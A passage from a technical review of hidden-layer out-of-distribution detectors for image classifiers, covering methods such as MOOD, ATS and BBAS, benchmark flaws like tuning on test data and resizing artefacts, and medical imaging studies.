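The OOD score at each exit is based on energy, but typical energies differ between exits. MOOD therefore takes the negative energy and subtracts its ID average at that exit. If the average is 4 at the first exit and 12 at the fifth, a value of 7 suggests an ID input at the first exit but an OOD input at the fifth. After this adjustment, one threshold works for all exits.

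The reduction in computation depends heavily on the images. It was 71.05% on the simplest of ten OOD sets and 22.02% on average. Most inputs in deployment are likely to be ID, so the amount of computation used there depends mainly on how complex the ID images are.

MOOD detected shift about as well as the energy score at the last exit. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, its average AUROC was 84.97%, compared with 84.51% for the last exit. In a separate comparison with fixed exits, always stopping at the fourth exit gave 85.31%, slightly more than MOOD's 85.07%, but needed about 11% more computation.

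Lin and colleagues also tested a greedy rule, which checks the exits in order and stops as soon as one of them rejects the input. Its FPR95 was 66.35%, compared with 57.09% for the complexity rule and 60.78% for choosing exits at random. The greedy rule can wrongly reject an ID image at every exit it checks, so false alarms may build up as they do when taking the maximum score across layers.

Compressed size measures how predictable the pixels are, not how hard the object is to recognise. A photograph of a fox on smooth snow may compress to a small file and so leave at the first exit, where the network has barely begun to combine edges into objects. The first exit had an average AUROC of 77.69%. Its accuracy on ID images was 65.37%, compared with 75.43% at the last exit. Random noise hardly compresses, so it passes through the entire network even though an early layer could probably detect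 it. Lin and colleagues found that earlier exits generally suit simpler datasets, but they tested whole datasets and didn't look for individual images like these.

### Using the hidden layers to adjust the output

We can also use hidden layers to adjust how much confidence we place in the logits. *ATS* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive temperature scaling, which uses these layers to compute a separate temperature for each input and divides the logits by it. A higher temperature makes the softmax probabilities more equal.

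The detector computes the mean activation of each layer, counting negative values as zero. It compares this mean with the training images, using F_l, the share of training images with a mean no higher than the input's. The two-sided p-value and the temperature are

p_l = 2 · min(F_l, 1 − F_l),

T(x) = −2 · Σ ln(p_l).

The temperature is Fisher's statistic, but here it doesn't need to follow a chi-squared distribution, because the final threshold comes from ID data. (If the mean lies above every training value, the formula gives p_l = 0 and an infinite temperature, so in practice p_l needs a lower limit.)

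The fox from the first example had logits of 2, 9 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, and the real cat had 8, 2 and 1. Suppose the fox has p-values of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50 in three hidden layers, and the cat has 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80.

| Input | Temperature | Softmax confidence before | Softmax confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 2.18 | 0.997 | 0.91 |
| Fox (OOD) | 11.04 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

With the earlier threshold of 0.90, the detector now accepts the cat and rejects the fox. The predicted classes don't change, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

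Krumpl and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 on eight OOD datasets. The table compares the average AUROC of softmax confidence, the temperature used alone as an OOD score, and the two together.

| Training data | Softmax | Temperature alone | Softmax with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 89.16% | 96.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.07% | 86.67% | 92.25% |

The combination did better than either part alone, so the hidden layers and the logits must fail on partly different images. For CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 78.46% to 31.21%. Adding the temperature to seven output-based detectors reduced their FPR95 by 29.62 percentage points on average. The exception was Places365, a set of scene images, on which all seven detectors got worse and the AUROC of softmax fell from 75.33% to 71.05%. A layer's mean activation is a very coarse summary, and for these scenes it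 apparently added more noise than useful information.

Gains were smaller for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where FPR95 fell by 7.91 points on average. Softmax's AUROC rose from 82.95% to 89.57%, but that of ASH-B, the best detector in the comparison, fell from 92.69% to 91.61%. ASH-B removes many penultimate-layer activations before computing the energy. Krumpl and colleagues found that later layers mattered more on ImageNet, except on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

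The energy score lost the most on ImageNet, with its AUROC falling from 85.53% to 79.94%. One likely reason is the number of layers. Each layer adds about 2 to the temperature of a typical ID input, so with dozens of layers the scaled logits become very small. For C classes and a large T,

log( sum of exp(logit / T) ) ≈ log C + (mean logit) / T.

The energy then depends mainly on the average logit, which is a poor indicator of whether any one class stands out. Softmax confidence still depends on how far the largest logit is above the average, which may explain why it benefits more from the same temperature.

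## Do the reported gains survive stricter tests?

Most of the strongest early results for hidden-layer detectors don't survive stricter tests. In 2018, Lee and colleagues' multi-layer Mahalanobis detector flagged 96% of house-number images as out-of-distribution (OOD) while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. In the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the same method had an AUROC of 73.90% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, compared with 91.21% for the energy score.

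Two flaws in the early experiments probably explain part of this gap. Researchers tuned detectors on samples of the OOD data they then used for testing, and some popular OOD images contained artifacts from faulty resizing. However, a hidden-layer detector from 2026 still does well on far-OOD data in experiments without either flaw.

### Tuning on the test shift

A small invented example shows how tuning inflates results. A detector can use either an early or a late layer, with these AUROC values:

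| Layer | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 65% |
| Late | 70% | 90% |

A researcher who picks the better layer for each test set reports 97% and 90%, an average of 93.5%. In deployment, nobody knows which shift is coming, so an engineer has to choose one layer and gets an average of 81% or 80%, depending on the choice. Using more test images doesn't close this gap, because the layers differ in what they detect.

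Wang and colleagues measured how well Abdelzad and colleagues' single-layer method works when the images used to choose the layer differ from the test images. They chose the layer using iSUN, a set of scene photographs, then tested the method on other OOD sets. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Network | LSUN | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.10% | 79.84% | 78.43% | 77.76% |
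| ResNet-34 | 51.91% | 67.05% | 79.00% | 86.25% |
| DenseNet-100 | 59.11% | 61.84% | 71.73% | 84.69% |

Wang and colleagues argue that iSUN images are about as complex as those in LSUN and TinyImageNet, so a layer chosen on iSUN should suit these two sets and do worse on simpler images. The results for VGG-16 partly fit this explanation. Its chosen layer had the highest AUROC on LSUN of the five detectors compared, and its AUROC fell to 58.10% on plain single-colour images. The results for the other two networks don't fit, because their chosen layers did worst on LSUN, which consists of scenes like iSUN. A layer chosen on images that resemble the test set may therefore still do badly on that set.

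Some methods lose more performance than others without any real OOD images. Without them, Lee and colleagues' detector detected less than half as many house-number images in one test, while Dong and colleagues' detector lost only about 5 points of AUROC.

Wang and colleagues' own detector, LA-OOD, also did well with artificial outliers. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, single layers had AUROCs from 60.20% to 91.62% on five OOD sets combined. LA-OOD reached 93.73%, beating the best layer without using OOD images to identify that layer. However, some of the test images were plain colours.

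### Separate images for tuning

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, provides separate OOD images for tuning. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the tests. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the OOD training images and the OOD test images, which Zhang and colleagues say turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

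Keeping the training outliers and test sets in separate classes doesn't remove the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure using extra training images from 597 ImageNet classes that were absent from the test sets. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 88.30% on near-OOD data, compared with 80.27% for softmax confidence in an ordinary network. On far-OOD data, its AUROC was 81.41%, below the 82.40% of a nearest-neighbour detector that used no OOD images.

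Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the extra training images and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Evidently, images from a similar source can help even when they share no classes with the test images. The images used to tune CIFAR detectors also come from TinyImageNet, so the near-OOD results may still slightly overstate how well tuned detectors perform.

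### How resizing leaves traces

When researchers shrink a photograph to CIFAR's size, a good method computes each new pixel from all the old pixels it replaces. Using only a few of them causes aliasing, which turns fine detail into false patterns.

Averaging each pair of pixels in a row with the values 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100 gives 50, 50, 50, 50, the grey a viewer would see from a distance. Keeping every second pixel gives all 0s, or all 100s if we start one pixel later. In a photograph, such errors produce jagged edges and speckle.

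Wang and colleagues replaced linear interpolation with Lanczos for this reason, but the choice of software may matter more than the choice of method. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, 2022) shows that the image library PIL widens its filter the more it shrinks an image, for both linear and Lanczos interpolation. Several other implementations keep the filter at a fixed width, which causes aliasing.

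### Detecting the artefacts without a network

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found the same problem independently. They examined the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet images that the creators of ODIN had released and that many later papers reused. (The ImageNet images come from a 200-class subset.) To find out how easy these images were to spot, they used a score that needs no neural network. It starts from the total variation of an image,

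TV(x) = sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring pixels,

and measures how far this value is from the average over the training images:

score = |TV(x) − mean TV of the training images|.

Total variation here is the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels. A smooth row of pixels with the values 10, 12, 14, 16 has a total variation of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while a speckled row with the values 10, 16, 12, 18 has 36 + 16 + 36 = 88. Each row's score is the distance between its total variation and the training average. If that average is 14, the scores are 2 and 74, so the speckled row is easy to detect.

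Tack and colleagues also made corrected versions of both datasets with a different resizing operation. The table combines the smoothness results from the appendix to *CSI* with the main paper's results for two detectors that use a ResNet-18. One is softmax confidence. The other trains a network without class labels to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and uses its performance on this task as the OOD score. CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset throughout, and all values are AUROC.

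| OOD data | Smoothness score | Softmax confidence | Rotation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 95.70% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.13% | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet, original | 90.53% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.76% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SVHN | 85.88% | 88.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% | 85.8% | 79.0% |

A single number computed from the pixels did better than either network on the original LSUN images, but was close to chance on the corrected ones. After the correction, the rotation detector lost 11.5 points on LSUN and 7.3 on ImageNet, while softmax confidence lost only 3.2 and 0.9, so the effect of the artefacts depends heavily on the detector.

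Resizing may not explain all of these losses, because the corrected datasets also contain different photographs. The new LSUN images come from LSUN's training set, and the new ImageNet images come from a 30-class subset, without four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Still, a change of subject alone is unlikely to have reduced the smoothness score from 95.70% to 44.13%.

The house-number images in SVHN don't have this resizing problem, but the smoothness score still detected them with an AUROC of 85.88%. A high AUROC on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

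### Why early layers are most exposed

The first layers of a convolutional network compare neighbouring pixels, so aliasing affects them most directly. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the one to its right. On the smooth row above, its outputs are 2, 2 and 2, and their mean is 2. On the speckled row, its outputs are 6, −4 and 6. A ReLU changes these to 6, 0 and 6, and their mean is 4. If this mean averages 2 across the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the speckled row is 5 standard deviations above average, regardless of what the picture shows.

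Wang and colleagues' heat maps suggest that real networks behave similarly. In a VGG-16, the detectors on early layers reacted to colours and textures, while those on the last layers reacted to objects and scenes. Training may also make later layers insensitive to speckle that doesn't help identify the class.

This evidence is still indirect, because Tack and colleagues didn't test a detector on early layers. Comparing papers doesn't fill the gap. On TinyImageNet, the single-layer method reached 96.8% in Abdelzad and colleagues' ResNet-44 and 67.05% in Wang and colleagues' ResNet-34, both trained on CIFAR-100. We can't tell how much of the 30-point difference comes from resizing, because the two teams used different networks and chose the layer with different images (Abdelzad's team used TinyImageNet itself, and Wang's used iSUN). A controlled test would shrink the same photographs in both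 ways and score every layer of one network on each version.

Some researchers kept using the flawed images after the problem was known. Zhang and colleagues, who exclude these images from their own benchmark, reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found that several used the images.

### Early multi-layer detectors on OpenOOD

The table shows AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data under OpenOOD v1.5's standard rules. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

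| Detector | Layers | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | several | 60.43% / 73.90% | 46.31% / 66.00% | 49.67% / 67.52% |
| Gram | several | 58.66% / 71.73% | 51.66% / 73.36% | 61.70% / 79.71% |
| Mahalanobis | penultimate | 84.20% / 89.72% | 58.69% / 69.39% | 55.44% / 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | penultimate | 89.80% / 92.20% | 80.15% / 82.92% | 76.99% / 86.38% |
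| Nearest neighbours | penultimate | 90.64% / 92.96% | 80.18% / 82.40% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| Energy | logits | 87.58% / 91.21% | 80.91% / 79.77% | 75.89% / 89.47% |

Adding earlier layers made the Mahalanobis detector worse in every comparison, by almost 24 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, the multi-layer version was slightly worse than random guessing.

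The extra layers don't fully explain the poor results, because the Mahalanobis detector also did poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K when it used only the penultimate layer. The Gram detector did better than this single-layer version on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and on both near- and far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, but it was well behind the energy score in every comparison.

Excluding the shrunken images can't fully explain why these results are so much lower than the original ones, since SVHN is still part of the far-OOD group for CIFAR, and both detectors did very well on it in their original papers. The benchmark also uses a different network, adapted code and separate images for tuning. The choice of network may matter a lot for the Gram detector, whose near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 4.83 points over three training runs, compared with 0.46 for energy. No experiment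 has separated these causes, so the table is better evidence of how these versions perform than of which flaw produced the early results.

### Strong competitors that use only late layers

A multi-layer detector also has to beat methods that make better use of the network's final layers. ReAct, ASH and ViM all start from the penultimate layer and don't use features from earlier ones.

ReAct caps the penultimate-layer activations because OOD inputs often produce a few very large ones. Suppose the logit for "dog" is the sum of four activations. A real dog produces 2, 2, 2, 2 and gets a logit of 8, while an OOD picture produces 0, 0, 10, 0 and gets a logit of 10. Capping each activation at 3 leaves the dog's logit at 8 but lowers the OOD picture's to 3.

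ASH sets most activations to zero and keeps the largest, which some versions then rescale. A later method, SCALE, rescales activations without setting any to zero.

ViM adds an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's existing classes. To compute the logit of this class, it finds the directions in which the penultimate activations of the training images vary most, measures how much of a new input's activation vector lies outside them, and rescales the result. The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score. For example, an input with logits of 5, 1 and 0 scores 0.73 if the extra logit is 6, and 0.02 if it is 1. ViM therefore uses the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found so informative, but it uses no layer before the penultimate one.

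On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, ReAct reached a far-OOD AUROC of 93.67% and ASH reached 95.74%, compared with 89.47% for energy. Training the network with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, the highest in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

These methods work better on some datasets and networks than on others. On CIFAR-10, ASH reached 75.27% on near-OOD data, compared with 88.03% for softmax confidence. With the transformer ViT-B/16, ASH was close to chance on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that was best on every benchmark.

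### A multi-layer detector from 2026

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, March 2026) provides the best recent evidence for using hidden layers. Its detector, BBAS, records the normal range of many measurements and counts how many of a new input's measurements fall outside their ranges.

1. For every channel in the chosen convolutional layers, compute the share of positions with a positive value before the ReLU, the lowest value and the highest value. Add the activations of the penultimate layer.
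2. Divide the training images of each class into clusters with similar patterns of active channels. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images, or about 70 for a class with 5,000.
3. For each cluster, record the minimum and maximum of every measurement. These limits form the cluster's "bounding box".
4. For a new input, count the measurements that fall outside the limits of each cluster in the predicted class. The lowest count is the OOD score.

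For example, if an input classified as a dog violates 40 limits of one dog cluster and 3 limits of another, its score is 3. An odd training image widens only its own cluster's limits, whereas in the Gram detector it widens the limits for the whole class.

A second version of the score accounts for uncertainty about the class by computing the count for every class and averaging the counts, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", and the counts are 3 for "dog" and 20 for "cat", the score is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.1.

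Yahiaoui and colleagues kept the network and scoring method the same and added convolutional layers one at a time, starting from the end of the network. The table gives the AUROC of the simple count.

| Layers used | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 90.04% | 92.52% | 79.62% | 83.48% |
| Plus last convolutional layer | 90.25% | 92.94% | 77.73% | 84.74% |
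| Plus last two | 90.67% | 94.47% | 77.45% | 88.03% |
| Plus last three | 90.75% | 95.24% | 77.05% | 90.01% |
| Plus last four | 90.68% | 95.45% | 76.21% | 89.91% |

This experiment isolates the contribution of earlier layers much better than a comparison between different detectors does. The extra layers clearly helped on far-OOD data, by up to 6.5 points for CIFAR-100. On near-OOD data, they made almost no difference for CIFAR-10 and reduced performance by up to 3.4 points for CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues argue that near-OOD images have much the same edges and textures as ID images, so measurements from earlier layers mostly add noise. But even the largest set of layers covers only the end of the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first few layers help.

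The next table compares the version with averaged counts to detectors that use only the last layers. The averaged version uses two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58% / 91.21% | 75.89% / 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% / 90.42% | 77.38% / 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% / 78.49% | 78.17% / 95.74% |
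| SCALE | 84.84% / 86.39% | 81.36% / 96.53% |
| ViM | 88.68% / 93.48% | 72.08% / 92.68% |
| BBAS, averaged counts | 90.74% / 94.50% | 78.60% / 95.11% |

BBAS did best on CIFAR-10, although nearest neighbours had almost the same near-OOD AUROC (90.64%). On ImageNet-1K, SCALE did better than BBAS on both OOD groups. BBAS was more consistent across the two datasets than ASH or SCALE, which matters to an engineer who can't test many detectors.

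We can't say how much the hidden layer contributed on ImageNet, because Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the layers separately only on CIFAR. In their transformer tests, BBAS had an AUROC of 82.33% on near-OOD data with ViT-B/16, compared with 80.09% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. But BBAS used only the output of the last block there, so this result doesn't show the hidden layer's contribution either.

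Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't use the benchmark's OOD images for tuning, because they found that BBAS wasn't very sensitive to its settings. However, they compared those settings on the benchmark's test sets, so the test results could have influenced the final design. The effect is probably small, since their default of two convolutional layers wasn't the best choice in any column of the layer comparison. (One number in their results looks like a copying mistake. They list 74.25% for the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on far-OOD ImageNet data, which is the single-layer result, while Zhang and colleagues report 67.52%.)

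### Deliberate attackers

Lee and colleagues also presented their detector as a way to recognise adversarial images, but success against such images doesn't show that a detector is secure. Attackers who know which detector a system uses can look for inputs that mislead the classifier and also appear normal to the detector. Checking more layers may make such inputs harder to find, but it doesn't guarantee that attackers will fail.

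Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that an OOD detector gives attackers another target, and that attackers can easily defeat existing methods. They also warn of a privacy risk in detectors that store information about individual training images, as nearest-neighbour methods do. The AUROC values above don't measure either risk, and the benchmark images weren't designed to get past a detector. If a system is likely to be attacked, its developers need to test it against attackers who know how the detector works.

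## When is sensitivity to low-level change useful, and when a false alarm?

Whether a detector should react to fog, blur or a new scanner depends on what its user wants an alarm to mean. Users may want a detector to flag:

- **Any change:** every input that differs from the training data, in content or only in appearance.
- **New content:** only inputs that belong to none of the known classes.
- **Likely errors:** inputs that the classifier will get wrong, whatever the reason.

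Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs receives a picture of a dog in light fog and still labels it correctly. A detector meant to catch any change should flag the picture, while detectors meant for the other two goals should accept it. A few more pictures are needed to distinguish all three goals.

| Picture | Classifier's answer | Any change | New content | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
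| Dog in light fog | dog | flag | accept | accept |
| Dog in thick fog | truck | flag | accept | flag |
| Fox in clear air | dog | flag | flag | flag |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa, as in some training images | cat | accept | accept | flag |

The same scores can have a high AUROC for one goal and a low AUROC for another. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines OOD inputs as those with unknown labels, but notes that the definition may change if the detector should also catch covariate shift. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) separates OOD detection from selective classification, in which a model declines to answer difficult ID inputs. It also describes a combined task in which the user decides how much weight to give each. Joint tests are still uncommon, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026).

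### Counting altered images as familiar

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced a test of the second goal that includes altered images of known classes among the in-distribution (ID) examples. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, a detector loses points for rating a foggy image of a dog as more unusual than an image of a fox.

The full-spectrum AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for clear and altered ID images, weighted by the number of each. If a detector orders 90% of ID-OOD pairs correctly when the ID image is clear and 40% when it is altered, and the test has equal numbers of clear and altered ID images, its full-spectrum AUROC is 65%.

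Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-1K, adding corrupted images from ImageNet-C, paintings and cartoons from ImageNet-R, and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data.

The added images make up about 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images, so the two near-OOD figures imply an AUROC of about 47% for softmax when all the ID images are altered. At that level, softmax scores an altered picture of a known object as more anomalous than a picture of an unknown object slightly more than half the time.

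Near-OOD AUROC fell least for MOS, which trains the classifier to sort classes into broader groups first, dropping from 72.85% to 66.17%. The best result, 69.66%, came from training with AugMix and detecting with SHE, which compares penultimate-layer activations with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

Zhang and colleagues argue against flagging altered images partly because a system that declines to classify flagged images would lose the benefit of a robust classifier. That benefit is lost only on images the classifier would have classified correctly. Their ResNet-50 was 76.18% accurate on ordinary images and 54.35% accurate on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the altered images. Rejecting all the altered images would lose about 17,000 correct answers and prevent about 33,000 wrong ones. A detector that does badly on the full-spectrum test may therefore still help avoid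 errors.

### SEM: subtracting appearance

Yang, Zhou and Liu also proposed a score, SEM, that uses an early layer to cancel out changes in appearance. For an input x,

SEM(x) = log p(t) − log p(s),

where t is the vector of top-layer features, and s contains the mean and standard deviation of every channel in the first layer. The densities p(t) and p(s) measure how common such values are in the training data, so a high SEM score means that the input looks normal.

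The formula depends on the assumption that the top layer's features combine content c and appearance s, which vary independently. Then p(t) = p(c) · p(s), and dividing by p(s) leaves p(c), the density of the content alone. Yang and colleagues estimate p(t) and p(s) with Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as a sum of several bell curves. In their digit experiments, they used three curves for the first layer and one per class for the top layer.

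Here is how the score might work on four inputs, with invented densities:

| Input | log p(t) | log p(s) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clear | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Dog, foggy | −12 | −9 | −3 |
| Fox, clear | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| House number | −14 | −12 | −2 |

The top layer alone rates the foggy dog as more unusual than the fox. SEM corrects this by giving both dogs the same score. However, it rates the house number as the most normal input, because subtracting log p(s) makes inputs with an unusual appearance score as more normal. The independence assumption fails here because house numbers differ from animal photographs in both content and appearance.

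Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks. The first uses a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and treats house numbers from SVHN and postal digits from USPS as altered ID images. SVHN was an OOD set in most of the experiments described so far, but it counts as ID here because it shows the same ten digits. The second uses CIFAR-10. The third simulates a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and then receives X-rays from two others. The table gives full-spectrum AUROC.

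| Training data | Group | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | near | 36.12% | 31.56% | 69.76% | 88.47% |
| MNIST | far | 54.93% | 54.20% | 67.53% | 69.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 71.55% | 65.91% | 72.50% | 75.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 72.27% | 67.01% | 74.38% | 78.42% |
| Chest X-rays | near | 21.70% | 45.47% | 79.96% | 97.24% |
| Chest X-rays | far | 29.73% | 53.20% | 82.42% | 81.72% |

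The MNIST results show how much the choice of goal matters. On notMNIST, a set of printed letters, energy's AUROC fell from 99.67% in the ordinary test to 25.49% in the full-spectrum test, while SEM's fell from 99.50% to 96.74%. In the ordinary test, a score computed only from first-layer statistics reached at least 99.79% on all six OOD sets. A detector can therefore pass the ordinary test using only appearance, much as the smoothness score did on badly resized images.

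The subtraction contributes less to SEM's near-OOD results than its design suggests. On MNIST, the top-layer density alone reached an AUROC of 87.28% on near-OOD data, 1.2 points below the full score. The subtraction helped more on far-OOD data, raising AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%. SEM also requires ten extra epochs of training, which raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.03% to 88.47%. Training for the same time with only the ordinary classification loss gave 86.55%.

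The gains can disappear at a fixed threshold. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, SEM's FPR95 was 86.77%, worse than energy's 82.71%. The X-ray benchmark is also small, with 375 altered ID images, all from patients with COVID-19. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses Zhang and colleagues' larger benchmarks partly for this reason. Its method trains text prompts for CLIP and doesn't score the hidden layers.

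### When a new device changes the diagnosis

Changes in appearance are harder to dismiss in medicine, where a new device can make a model fail on conditions it was trained to recognize. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested three health models on data from other sources. Accuracy fell from 92.05% to 74.00% for skin lesions, from 82.01% to 26.67% for Parkinson's disease, and from 78.50% to 2.10% for lung sounds.

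The last figure is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, so the model must have been making systematic errors. An alarm would have been useful for all three datasets, although a full-spectrum test would count most of their inputs as familiar.

### Chest X-rays: the best layer varies with the abnormality

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to measure the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a network, such as each convolution or ReLU.

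The first tests used scans with artificial marks added. A ResNet-18 detected grey squares best in its earlier layers and poorly in its last hidden layer. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and layer weights fitted to one kind of mark worsened detection of the other.

They then tested two real changes. In one, the network learned to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from scans without medical devices, and the OOD scans showed pacemakers. In the other, it learned from men's scans, and the OOD scans were of women. The table gives AUROC.

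| Detector | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG-16 | Women, ResNet-18 | Women, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best single layer, chosen with OOD data | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

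In the ResNet, the best position was after operation 51 for pacemakers and after operation 44 for women's scans. These positions are close together, so the clearer result is that the last hidden layer did slightly worse than softmax in every column. Leaving that layer out of the sum raised AUROC by up to 6.9 points.

Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest using several detectors instead of one sum. They divided the network into four parts, gave each its own threshold, and raised an alarm if any part exceeded its threshold. On both tasks together, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans rejected) was 71.40%, compared with 68.14% for a weighted sum. They call this an upper bound because they tuned the thresholds on the OOD tasks themselves. Even so, if the two error rates were equal, the detector would reject about 29% of ordinary scans.

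These experiments measured only detection, so they don't show whether the network diagnosed the unfamiliar scans less accurately. That question matters most for the women's scans, because pleural effusion is the same condition in both sexes, and a system that rejected every woman's scan would be useless for half of its patients. An alarm here is useful mainly to warn the developers that their training data are incomplete.

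The best layer also varied widely for skin images. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, trained on 25,331 pictures of eight kinds of skin disease and chose a separate layer for each of six OOD sets. In a DenseNet-121, the best layer was 3 for close-ups of skin without a lesion, 39 for colorectal tissue and 74 for healthy skin in photographs from social networks. Because they chose these layers using the OOD sets, the results show how much the best depth varies but don't provide a rule for finding it.

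### Tissue and brain images in vision-language models

Rai and colleagues tested two medical versions of CLIP, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, on tissue and brain images. The tissue images came from MIDOG, which contains dividing and non-dividing cells from stained slides. For these, the near-OOD images came from other cancers, species and imaging conditions, and the far-OOD images showed cervical and breast cells prepared in other ways. The brain images were MRI scans from OASIS, with CT scans as near-OOD data and scans from two other MRI datasets as far-OOD data.

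Their finding that early layers work best for tissue and middle layers for brain scans came from UniMedCLIP. Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC for the final layer alone, then for a combination of layers chosen by entropy.

| Images | Model | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | UniMedCLIP | 50.5% / 54.6% | 84.3% / 97.4% |
| Tissue | BioMedCLIP | 52.7% / 36.4% | 46.3% / 99.5% |
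| Brain | UniMedCLIP | 55.2% / 100.0% | 8.6% / 99.2% |
| Brain | BioMedCLIP | 90.4% / 97.3% | 49.0% / 100.0% |

Intermediate layers helped greatly on far-OOD data and brain scans, but on near-OOD tissue the combination was barely better than chance in one model and worse than chance in the other. The layer comparison averages near- and far-OOD results, so early layers probably did well on tissue mostly because of the far-OOD images, which look very different.

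Hospitals are more likely to encounter near-OOD changes, such as slides from a new scanner. UniMedCLIP accepted 94.4% of these images at the usual threshold. Accepting them is safe only if the diagnostic model still works on them, but Rai and colleagues measured just detection.

### Brain scans that look wrong but cause no errors

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023) provide the most useful medical evidence in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, because they measured detection and model performance on many of the same scans. They trained networks on 651 patients to outline tumours in three-dimensional brain MRI scans, fitted the detectors on another 200 patients and tested on 400. The OOD data were 7,796 scans in 20 groups.

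The study also included a control set of 74 scans of the same kind from another hospital. The model outlined tumours as accurately in these scans as in its own test scans, so a detector should not flag them, and the detector's AUROC on them should be close to 50%.

The comparison of single-layer and multi-layer detectors applies three single-layer methods to every convolutional layer and averages each method's scores. Spectral signatures compare summaries of how a layer's channels vary together, prototypes compare average features within each predicted region, and MD Pool is a Mahalanobis detector. A fourth method, FRODO, already averages Mahalanobis distances over all layers. In table cells with two values, the first is for one layer and the second for all layers.

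| Detector | All 20 OOD groups | Unfamiliar diagnoses | Control scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 84% / 93% | 59% / 92% | 56% / 84% |
| Prototypes | 72% / 81% | 86% / 98% | 36% / 48% |
| MD Pool | 79% / 86% | 28% / 58% | 42% / 40% |
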